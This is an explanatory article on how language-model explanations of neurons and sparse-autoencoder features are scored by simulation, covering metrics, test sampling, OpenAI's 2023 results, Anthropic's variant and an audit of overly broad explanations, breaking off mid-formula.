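# Automated scoring of neuron and feature explanations: precision, recall and the cost of the judge

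## Why explanations of neurons and features are scored by prediction

In automated interpretability, one language model describes the inner workings of another. The describing model reads texts that activate a small part of the other model, such as a neuron, then writes a sentence or two about what those texts have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this approach at OpenAI to every neuron of one model. Because a fluent explanation can still be wrong, they also scored each one by how well a model given only the explanation could predict when the neuron would be active.

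Researchers now use these scores to help decide which explanations to trust and how to improve the models that write them. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that researchers who develop a new tool for taking language models apart often use such scores to compare it with older tools.

### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers in successive layers and uses the last list to predict the next token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. If a neuron had a high activation on French words and zero on everything else, "French words" would be a good explanation of it.

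Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but any one concept is absent from most texts, so the overlaps seldom cause confusion.

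Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on/off neuron and four equally common concepts. Only one concept can be present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron is active for one concept, the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is active for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though no concepts overlap.

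A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that offers a way around the problem. It rewrites the model's internal state at a token as a sum of a few items from a very large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers inside the language model, b is a constant offset, and each d is a fixed direction, or pattern across the neurons. Each f is the activation of one feature and sets how much of that feature's direction goes into the sum. The autoencoder computes all the activations at once as f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). Training sets W, b and c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

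Training has two competing goals, which are to make the sum reproduce x closely and to keep nearly all the activations at zero. Bricken and colleagues enforced the zeros by penalizing the total activation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set all but the k largest activations at each token to zero. The resulting features tend to be easier to describe than neurons. The web page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature for words related to cats, which becomes active on "I like cats".

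The drawback is that there are a very large number of features to describe. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and the largest autoencoders have about a million features each. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of those were dead, meaning they never became active over a long stretch of text.

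People cannot label units at this scale by hand, which is the reason OpenAI gave for automating the work. It set out to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At five minutes per neuron, labeling them all would take one person about thirteen years of full-time work. At the same pace, the 16 million features from GPT-4 would take more than 660 years.

### Subject model, explainer and judge

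Bills and colleagues divided the task among three roles, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model is the one under study, in this case GPT-2 XL. The explainer receives texts with one neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. The judge receives the explanation and some texts without their activations, and predicts where the neuron is active. Bills and colleagues had their judge predict a number for every token, so they called it a simulator.

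One model can fill two of the roles. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator in the original work, and McDougall and colleagues describe a model that writes an explanation and then uses it to sort texts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that the procedure for neurons also works for features with little change.

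Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version for features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first run the subject model over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. One real feature they use as an example is active in fragments such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

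The explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, then receives 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each example. For this feature it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that they often indicate a return or reversal.

The judge then receives that explanation with five new fragments. It outputs yes for "We needed to go back-to", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", and no for a fragment about a baritone and one about students entering. The researchers have already recorded the feature's activations on all five, so they can mark each answer right or wrong.

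The test fragments have to be new to the explainer, because an explanation that merely listed the explainer's own examples would do very well on those examples and badly on others. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, therefore advise keeping the texts for testing separate from the texts for explaining. Researchers generally do this. For example, in *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training better sparse autoencoders, the explainer sees 15 texts per feature and a separate judge makes predictions on 15 others.

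### An explanation as a prediction rule

Scoring by prediction treats an explanation such as "French words" as a rule for sorting texts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues read an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on "all and only" the texts that refer to some concept. The claim is wrong if the neuron is active on texts that the explanation does not cover, or inactive on texts that it does.

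Other ways of checking explanations handle this less well. Researchers commonly, especially with image models, show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. Every input in that test activates the neuron, so the test cannot show whether the explanation also fits thousands of inputs that don't. Another method compares the explanation with a reference description written by a person. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes a single correct description exists and that somebody has found it, which is doubtful for a polysemantic neuron. Prediction needs no reference description, because the predictions are checked against the subject model's own activations.

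For features, it is usually enough to predict whether the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues point out that a given feature activates on less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. Predicting the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it is expected to be active, and zero everywhere else, would therefore capture most of the variation. Neurons also need a threshold for what counts as active, such as the top 5% of activations.

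While working on the OpenAI project, Leo Gao found a neuron that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "can't". An explainer might describe a feature that behaves this way as "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, or as "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, uses a nearly identical feature to illustrate the same two failures.

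An explanation can easily be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that it becomes too broad when it leaves out the context that a unit depends on, and too narrow when it captures only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the most strongly activating texts writes concise, specific explanations that miss many of the weaker cases. Showing it examples from the whole range of activations can make its explanations too broad.

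### Measuring the two kinds of error

Some invented numbers show how the standard measures treat each mistake. Take 1,000 short texts, of which 12 contain "don't stop" and 8 contain "can't stop". Another 80 contain "stop" in some other setting, such as "bus stop", and the remaining 900 do not contain the word at all. Assume that the judge applies every explanation flawlessly. With the broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", its answers come out as follows:

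| | Feature active | Feature not active |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers yes | 20 true positives (TP) | 80 false positives (FP) |
| Judge answers no | 0 false negatives (FN) | 900 true negatives (TN) |

The narrow explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", gives 12 true positives, no false positives, 8 false negatives and 980 true negatives.

Precision is the share of the texts picked out by the explanation that really do activate the feature:

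precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The broad explanation has a precision of 20/100, or 0.20, while the narrow one scores a perfect 1. Recall is the share of the activating texts that the explanation picks out:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Here the broad explanation scores 1, and the narrow one scores 12/20, or 0.60. Papers can use the names precision and recall in opposite ways, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing results. Some researchers treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, rather than the concept as a predictor of the neuron, and Oikarinen and colleagues show that this swaps the two names.

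The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The broad explanation gets 0.33 and the narrow one 0.75.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is of little use for a unit that is rarely active. A judge that answered no to all 1,000 texts would be right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by working out the share of right answers separately for active and inactive texts, then averaging the two:

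balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The judge that always answers no now gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The broad explanation gets 0.96 and the narrow one 0.80, the reverse of their order under F1. The 80 false positives are most of the judge's 100 yes answers, so its precision is low, but they are only a small part of the 980 inactive texts. The choice of measure can therefore determine which of two flawed explanations looks better.

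Some judges give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits these cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the active text ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one active and one inactive text

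An AUROC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every active text above every inactive one. If the judge answers only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

Finally, the Pearson correlation compares two lists of numbers, so it can take the strength of activations into account. With a for the true activations, p for the predicted ones, and a bar for the average of each list:

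r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, around 0 if the two have no linear relation, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Doubling every prediction, or adding the same amount to each, leaves r unchanged, so a judge has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the broad explanation has a correlation of 0.43 and the narrow one 0.77. Bills and colleagues used this measure with their simulator, applying it to individual tokens rather than whole texts.

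## How simulation scoring works, step by step

### Writing the explanation

Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4, the explainer, some of the excerpts with the highest activations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues had found that this worked better than using random excerpts.

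Later accounts differ on how many excerpts OpenAI used. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that OpenAI used 60,000 excerpts and showed the explainer the top five for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 excerpts and a top 20. Five and 20 may both be right, since *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to features, collects the 20 fragments with the highest activations and passes only five of them to GPT-4.

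The researchers rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 before giving them to GPT-4, with 10 standing for the highest activation in the excerpts. If a neuron peaked at 4.2, an activation of 2.1 would appear as 5. The prompt listed the text one token per line, with each token followed by its number. It also included a few other neurons with their explanations, as examples of the kind of answer to give.

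This layout is hard to read, because a number interrupts the text after every token. It is also long. Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes four times as many tokens as the text itself, and they tried four alternatives. "Summary" leaves the excerpt intact and lists the most strongly activating tokens after it. "Highlight" puts square brackets around those tokens in the text. The other two formats combine the list with the brackets, and one of them also gives the activation values. The table shows the average simulation scores for neurons drawn at random from all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL:

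| Prompt format | Tokens per prompt | Score with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score with GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

When GPT-3.5, the weaker explainer, wrote the explanations, all four alternative formats did better than the original, and Summary brought GPT-3.5 about level with GPT-4. With GPT-4, the differences between formats were too small to be statistically significant.

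Human ratings followed the same pattern. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format produced them. The Summary format raised GPT-3.5's average from 3.5 to 4.3, while GPT-4 averaged about 4.4 with either format. Adding the activation values to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's scores, so Lee and colleagues suspect that explainers struggle with too much complexity.

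### Predicting an activation for every token

The simulator received instructions to predict the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10, along with a note that most activations would be 0. The prompt again included a few worked examples from other neurons.

A language model does not produce a single next token directly. It first gives every possible next token a probability. Bills and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average prediction, known as the expected value:

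predicted activation = [0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)] / [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(10)]

Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 0.45 to "0", 0.27 to "7" and 0.18 to "8", and the remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that are not numbers. Dividing the three probabilities by their total, 0.90, gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted activation is then 0 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.7. Taking only the most likely number would have given 0, even though the probability of a strong activation (7 or 8) was 0.5.

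The simpler of the two ways to collect these probabilities is to query the simulator once per token. Each prompt contains the explanation and the text up to and including one token, and the simulator predicts the activation on that token. Leaving out the later text doesn't put the simulator at a disadvantage, because GPT-2 XL also computes each activation without it. But testing one explanation on ten 64-token excerpts this way takes 640 queries.

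The other way is to predict the activations for all the tokens in an excerpt at once. The prompt lists every token, with the word "unknown" where its activation should be. As a language model processes a prompt, it calculates probabilities for the next token at every position, even though that token is already there. Without the simulator writing anything, the researchers can therefore read the probability it gave each number from 0 to 10 in place of each "unknown".

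For instance, the model might give 0.90 to "unknown", 0.05 to "0", 0.03 to "7" and 0.02 to "8". Leaving out "unknown" and rescaling the rest gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the prediction is still 3.7.

This only works if the model assigns some probability to a number after a long column of "unknown". The worked examples in the prompt ensure this because their activations start as "unknown" and switch to real numbers partway through, so a number could always come next. All the activations in the tested excerpt stay hidden, so a wrong guess on one token cannot affect the guesses on later ones. Ten excerpts now need ten queries instead of 640.

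However, the method requires the probabilities at every position in the prompt. Anyone running an open-weight model can read these directly, but companies that sell access to closed models often return only the generated text, or probabilities for that text alone. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator instead of GPT-4 because OpenAI's public service did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives the same reason for simulating with GPT-3.5. Token-by-token querying needs probabilities for only one newly written token.

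Another solution is to have the judge write its predictions as ordinary text. OpenAI built a simulator of this kind, in which the model copies the excerpt and adds a number after each token. This method needs no probabilities, but each number can depend on the ones already written. If the copy does not match the original, the program sets every prediction for that excerpt to zero.

Researchers in 2026 were still using both approaches. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Gemini Flash returns a list of numbers between 0 and 10, which can be decimals. Chen asks the judge about each token separately and uses the expected value of each answer.

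### Turning the predictions into a score

Bills and colleagues calculated the simulation score, a Pearson correlation, over the tokens of all the test excerpts together, rather than scoring each excerpt and averaging the results. Ten excerpts give 640 pairs of true and simulated activations. If a feature is inactive throughout an excerpt, its true activations there are all zero, so the formula for that excerpt alone would divide zero by zero. In the combined list, that excerpt still counts, because the score falls if the simulator predicts strong activations there.

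The correlation formula shows why the scale and offset of the predictions don't matter. Multiply every prediction p by a positive number c and add a constant k. The average prediction changes in the same way, from p̄ to cp̄ + k. The distance of each prediction from the average is therefore

(cp + k) − (cp̄ + k) = c(p − p̄)

The constant k has disappeared. The factor c now multiplies both the top of the correlation formula and the bottom (where the square root of c² is c), so it cancels.

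Suppose five tokens have true activations of 0, 0, 1.5, 0 and 3, and predictions of 1, 1, 4, 1 and 7. No prediction equals the true activation, but each is twice the true activation plus one, so the correlation is a perfect 1.

This is convenient because the simulator's scale is arbitrary. One neuron may peak at 3 and another at 30, and a short explanation such as "French words" doesn't include that information. A measure that compared the numbers directly would first have to convert the predictions into each neuron's units. But some errors don't lower the score. In the example above, the simulator wrongly predicted weak activity on every inactive token and still got a perfect score.

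The square of a simulation score is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.5 to 25%. When a unit is rarely active, most of the variation comes from a few strong activations, so missing one of them can lower the score more than many small errors elsewhere.

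Bills and colleagues at OpenAI also tested explanations more directly, by replacing the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. This test took a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht note that correlation proved to be a reasonable substitute. Bills and colleagues also checked that people tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores, because they were concerned that an explanation might help the simulator in a way a human reader could not understand.

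### Choosing the texts for the test

Texts drawn at random would make the most natural test, since they show how a neuron or feature behaves in ordinary use, but they contain very few activations. Suppose a feature is active on one token in every 1,000. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, and so an average of about 0.3 active tokens. If the activations are scattered independently, there is a 73% chance that the excerpts contain none, and then no correlation can be calculated. If they contain exactly one, the whole score depends on how the simulator handles that token. Collecting about 20 active tokens would take more than 300 excerpts.

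OpenAI used top-and-random sampling. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the simulator predicts activations on five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. The top excerpts guarantee some activations to predict, and the random ones usually show whether the simulator can also recognize ordinary text with little activation. OpenAI also reported a random-only score, based on five random excerpts.

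Top-and-random scores vary less by chance, but they give more weight to a unit's strongest activations. A feature that activates strongly on legal terms and weakly on many other things may look as if it responds only to legal terms. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a rarely active feature, the test mainly measures whether the judge can tell large activations from zero.

Atkinson and Feucht suggest why OpenAI might have wanted this emphasis. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does, but top-and-random scores can still show how well the method would work if researchers solved polysemanticity, for example by finding better units to explain.

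The approach soon became common for features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses five texts of each kind and requires the random ones to include some variation in activation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) has GPT-4o write the explanation from eight top texts, then tests its predictions on four top and four random ones.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

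Most of the explanations in OpenAI's May 2023 results scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones.

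Scores fell in later layers, and the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early ones. This may be because later layers build on earlier ones and so represent more complex things, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* suggests for features. Later units may also be easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Scores also dropped sharply in larger subject models. OpenAI thought this might be because those models' later layers are harder to explain.

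A score may be low because the explanation is wrong, because the simulator cannot apply a correct one, or because no short explanation exists. OpenAI investigated these possibilities by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

More capable models wrote explanations that scored higher, but the improvement was slow. OpenAI paid contractors to write explanations too, and concluded that even GPT-4's were worse than people's. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes the same comparison more favorably, saying that GPT-4's explanations came very close to the average human explanation when both had similar data. It adds that the models had trouble with patterns that depend on the previous or next token instead of the current one.

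Larger simulators also made better predictions, though they still did not match people. Scores therefore partly reflect the simulator's limits, and the same explanation of the same neuron can score higher with a stronger simulator.

Scores also rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations. The researchers asked it to think of possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had it rewrite the explanation using the results. This can help when an explanation is too broad. For example, the "don't stop" neuron would not activate on a text about a bus stop, which would rule out "the word 'stop'" as its explanation.

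Other experiments changed what the method had to explain. OpenAI got better scores by training subject models with different activation functions, the formulas that determine how strongly a neuron responds to its input. It also looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain than single ones. Such a combination is called a direction, and its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of many neurons:

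a = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

Here each x is the activation of one neuron, and the weights v define the direction. The search started from random weights and repeated two steps. First, GPT-4 explained the current direction and simulated its activations. Then the researchers kept the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the weights to increase their correlation with a. Because the correlation then changes smoothly with the weights, the researchers could use calculus to find the small adjustments that would raise it fastest.

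In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. A score of 0.718 means that about 52% of a unit's variation is explained, while a score of 0.147 means about 2%. Atkinson and Feucht report that 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons.

This was good evidence that single neurons were part of the problem, and that the same layer contained much more predictable patterns. But the search had adjusted the directions to get high scores, while the neurons were taken from GPT-2 XL unchanged. The comparison does not show that the model uses those directions.

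Sparse autoencoders find their directions without using explanations or scores, so they avoid this difficulty. Later in 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared samples of 150 units and found that autoencoder features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and two older kinds of decomposition. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

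Even features often got modest scores, as the first five in one layer of a small model show:

| Explanation (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

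Meaningless features can score above zero, so zero is not a safe baseline. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Gemini Flash made predictions for features from several trained autoencoders and from one with random, untrained weights. The untrained features scored much worse, but their average was still clearly above zero. The judge made its predictions on the same texts the explainer had used, which may have raised the scores.

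### Anthropic's test across the whole range of activations

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic changed both the texts and the correlation used in the test. They were concerned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the strongest activations, because their other meanings appear at lower activations.

For each feature, Claude wrote an explanation and then used it to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each, for a total of 540 predictions. That is fewer than the 640 in OpenAI's test, but they come from 60 separate places in the training text instead of ten. Such short examples may leave out context that the feature depends on.

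The researchers drew half of the examples from across the feature's range of activations. In their manual analysis, they had divided the range between zero and the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. They acknowledged that completely random texts would have been the most principled choice, but including more activations gave a more accurate correlation. They used weighting to correct for oversampling texts on which the feature was active.

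They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, instead of the Pearson correlation. It replaces each number with its position when the list is sorted from lowest to highest, gives tied numbers the average of their positions, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two sets of positions. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the predictions are 0, 5, 7 and 8. The predictions are in the right order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only about 0.70, because the predictions do not show how far the last activation is above the rest.

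A rank correlation therefore rewards putting weak, medium and strong activations in the right order, and one extreme value cannot dominate the result. But it is sensitive to small differences near zero. If a feature is inactive on 400 tokens, their true activations are all tied, so a judge that predicts 0 for some of them and 1 for others will score lower, even if that difference is tiny compared with the feature's strong activations.

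Sometimes Claude predicted the same number for every token, usually 0. Correlation is undefined for constant predictions, so the researchers recorded a score of 0. A 0 in their data can therefore mean either that the predictions were unrelated to the activations or that Claude predicted the feature would be inactive on every token.

Features scored significantly higher than neurons on this test, and human judgment supported the result. One researcher rated 412 activation intervals from 162 units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The ratings reflected how specific the explanation was and how well it matched the unit's behavior. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median for feature intervals was 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The explanations also fit strong activations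 better than weak ones, which a test based mainly on top-activating texts would probably miss.

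## How an overly broad explanation can score well

### The same explanation on different texts

A simulation score reflects only the mistakes that the test texts happen to expose. Take the "don't stop" neuron from OpenAI's study and the explanation "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. The sentence "Please don't stop at this stop" has six tokens if each word counts as one. The neuron is active on the first "stop" only, but a simulator that follows the explanation predicts activity on both:

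| | Please | don't | stop | at | this | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The true activations average 1.5 and the predictions average 3, so the correlation is

r = 54 / √(67.5 × 108) ≈ 0.63

If the sentence is instead "Please don't stop at this house", the predictions match the activations exactly and the score is 1.0. The explanation is just as wrong, but nothing in this sentence reveals the error.

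EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall because a simulator can mark the word "stop" as active in every context and still achieve a high correlation. According to Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao was the first on the OpenAI team to notice that explanations were overly broad.

The correlation formula is not the source of the bias. Suppose that all activations are equally strong, that the simulator predicts either full activity or none, and that it catches every activation. The formula then simplifies to

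r = √(precision × share of inactive tokens predicted correctly)

When activations are rare, the second factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the square root of precision. By the same algebra, an explanation that produces no false positives but misses some activations scores roughly the square root of its recall. On a large random sample, the two kinds of error therefore lower the score by about the same amount.

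Top-and-random sampling upsets this balance. A test might use ten 64-token excerpts, with "don't stop" appearing once in each of the five top excerpts. The five random excerpts are unlikely to contain a counterexample such as "bus stop". If they contain none, the explanation "the word 'stop'" scores 1.0, and if they contain one, it still scores 0.91. Over a large body of text in which only one "stop" in five activates the neuron, the same explanation would score about 0.45.

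Text length can also affect the score. Chen had one judge score the same explanations on short snippets from a public database and on longer stretches of ordinary text. The scores were higher on the snippets for 44 of 49 features. The snippets were also centered on the strongest activation, but a follow-up comparison that varied length and centering separately showed that the gap came from length.

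### The chance of drawing a counterexample

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a calculation of how easily a top-and-random test can miss a false positive. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The test can expose the error only if one of its texts contains "2001".

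Let n be the share of all texts that contain "2001". A randomly drawn text lacks it with probability 1 − n, and five independent draws all lack it with probability (1 − n)⁵. The chance that at least one of the five contains a counterexample is therefore

1 − (1 − n)⁵ = 5n − 10n² + … ≈ 5n

The approximation holds when n is small, because the later terms are tiny. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of drawing a counterexample is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation would get a perfect score in about 99.5% of tests. A test would need roughly 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample.

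The calculation leaves out the top excerpts, which could also contain "2001" because years often appear close together, so the real chance of catching this error is probably somewhat higher. But a sample of five random texts often misses even common counterexamples. If 8% of texts contain "stop" in a setting that does not activate the neuron, the sample will include at least one of them only 34% of the time.

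Oikarinen and colleagues checked the effect of sampling on real units from vision and language models. They began with labels showing which inputs contain the concept that best describes a unit. To imitate an explanation that is too broad, they added the label to randomly chosen inputs until about twice as many had it. To imitate one that is too narrow, they removed about half of the labels at random. A good measure should give the altered labels a lower score than the original ones. The table shows how often each measure did so, with a drop of at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1:

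| Measure | Score fell when labels were too narrow | Score fell when labels were too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation detected nearly every overly broad set of labels when computed on all the inputs. When computed on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% by activation and 25 random ones, it missed about four in ten. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that including so many strongly activating inputs brings the test closer to measuring recall alone.

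The choice of sample also affected whether the correct explanation scored highest. In a separate experiment on units whose correct concepts were known, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each method ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, while the top-and-random version reached 0.66.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

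Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's explanations directly. They randomly chose 300 that had scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each neuron.

One set of sentences was used to test for false positives. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, then wrote a sentence containing each one. If the neuron stayed inactive on a listed word or phrase, that was a false positive. Because the list was based on the explanation rather than on random text, "2001" would have had a good chance of being included, however rare it was in ordinary writing.

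The researchers used the other set to look for activations that the explanation missed. They searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 which of the words fit the explanation. In one example, GPT-3.5 checked 20 words against the explanation "color-related words". It accepted "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue", and left out others such as "narrow" and "grandchildren".

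In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because language models do not receive the individual letters in a token. The researchers used a simple program to check those cases, and excluded incorrect and ambiguous sentences from the test.

On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the activations they predicted did not occur, and they missed half of the activations that did. Their average F1 score was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's explanations did contain real information. Explanations about the form of words had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

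Some explanations were too broad and too narrow at once. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it was active on days only when they followed the word "on", so the explanation was too broad. The explanation was also too narrow, because the neuron was active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on".

Another neuron, explained as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words for large or major changes. Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations that had missed activations and found at least six in which the missed words were opposites of the concept described. More often, the neuron responded to a coherent concept with no clear connection to the explanation, as expected from a polysemantic neuron.

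Grouping neurons with similar explanations did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict from the neurons' activations whether a text fit the explanation. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons it rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the improvement came from using more neurons rather than from the explanations.

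These results are compatible with the original scores. Bills and colleagues said a score of at least 0.8 meant that an explanation accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so weak activations mattered as much as strong ones. This probably lowered recall, since weak activations are often harder to explain. Their precision figure also gives every listed word equal weight, so it does not estimate how often an explanation would be wrong on ordinary text.

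Across the 300 neuron explanations in the audit, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. Taken at face value, this correlation means that a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate explanation.

This figure should be interpreted carefully because every explanation in the audit had scored at least 0.8, and restricting one variable to a narrow range weakens its correlation with anything else. Suppose the true correlation across all neurons were 0.6, and scores varied four times as much among all neurons as among these 300. If the relationship were linear with even scatter, the correlation within the group would be only about 0.18. Noise would weaken it further, since each neuron's precision is estimated from about 20 sentences.

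With 300 pairs, a correlation of −0.1 is also barely distinguishable from zero. The audit is good evidence that an explanation scoring 0.95 deserves little more trust than one scoring 0.82, but it can't show whether an explanation scoring 0.8 is better than one scoring 0.2.

### Why rare features make precision harder to measure

The neurons that Huang and colleagues studied were active often enough that searching for errors was manageable. Most sparse autoencoder features activate much less often, so even a very low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives.

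Suppose a feature is active on one text in 10,000. An explanation picks out all of those texts, along with 1% of the texts on which the feature is inactive. The table compares a balanced test of 200 texts, half of them active, with a million texts drawn from the corpus (the full body of text). The balanced test contains exactly the expected number of false positives:

| | Balanced test | Corpus |
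|---|---|---|
| Active texts picked out | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Inactive texts picked out | 1 of 100 | 9,999 of 999,900 |
| Precision | 99% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Correlation of yes/no answers | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The explanation is the same in both columns, and so are its error rates. Only the share of active texts has changed. With p for that share and f for the share of inactive texts that the explanation wrongly picks out, precision is

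precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × f]

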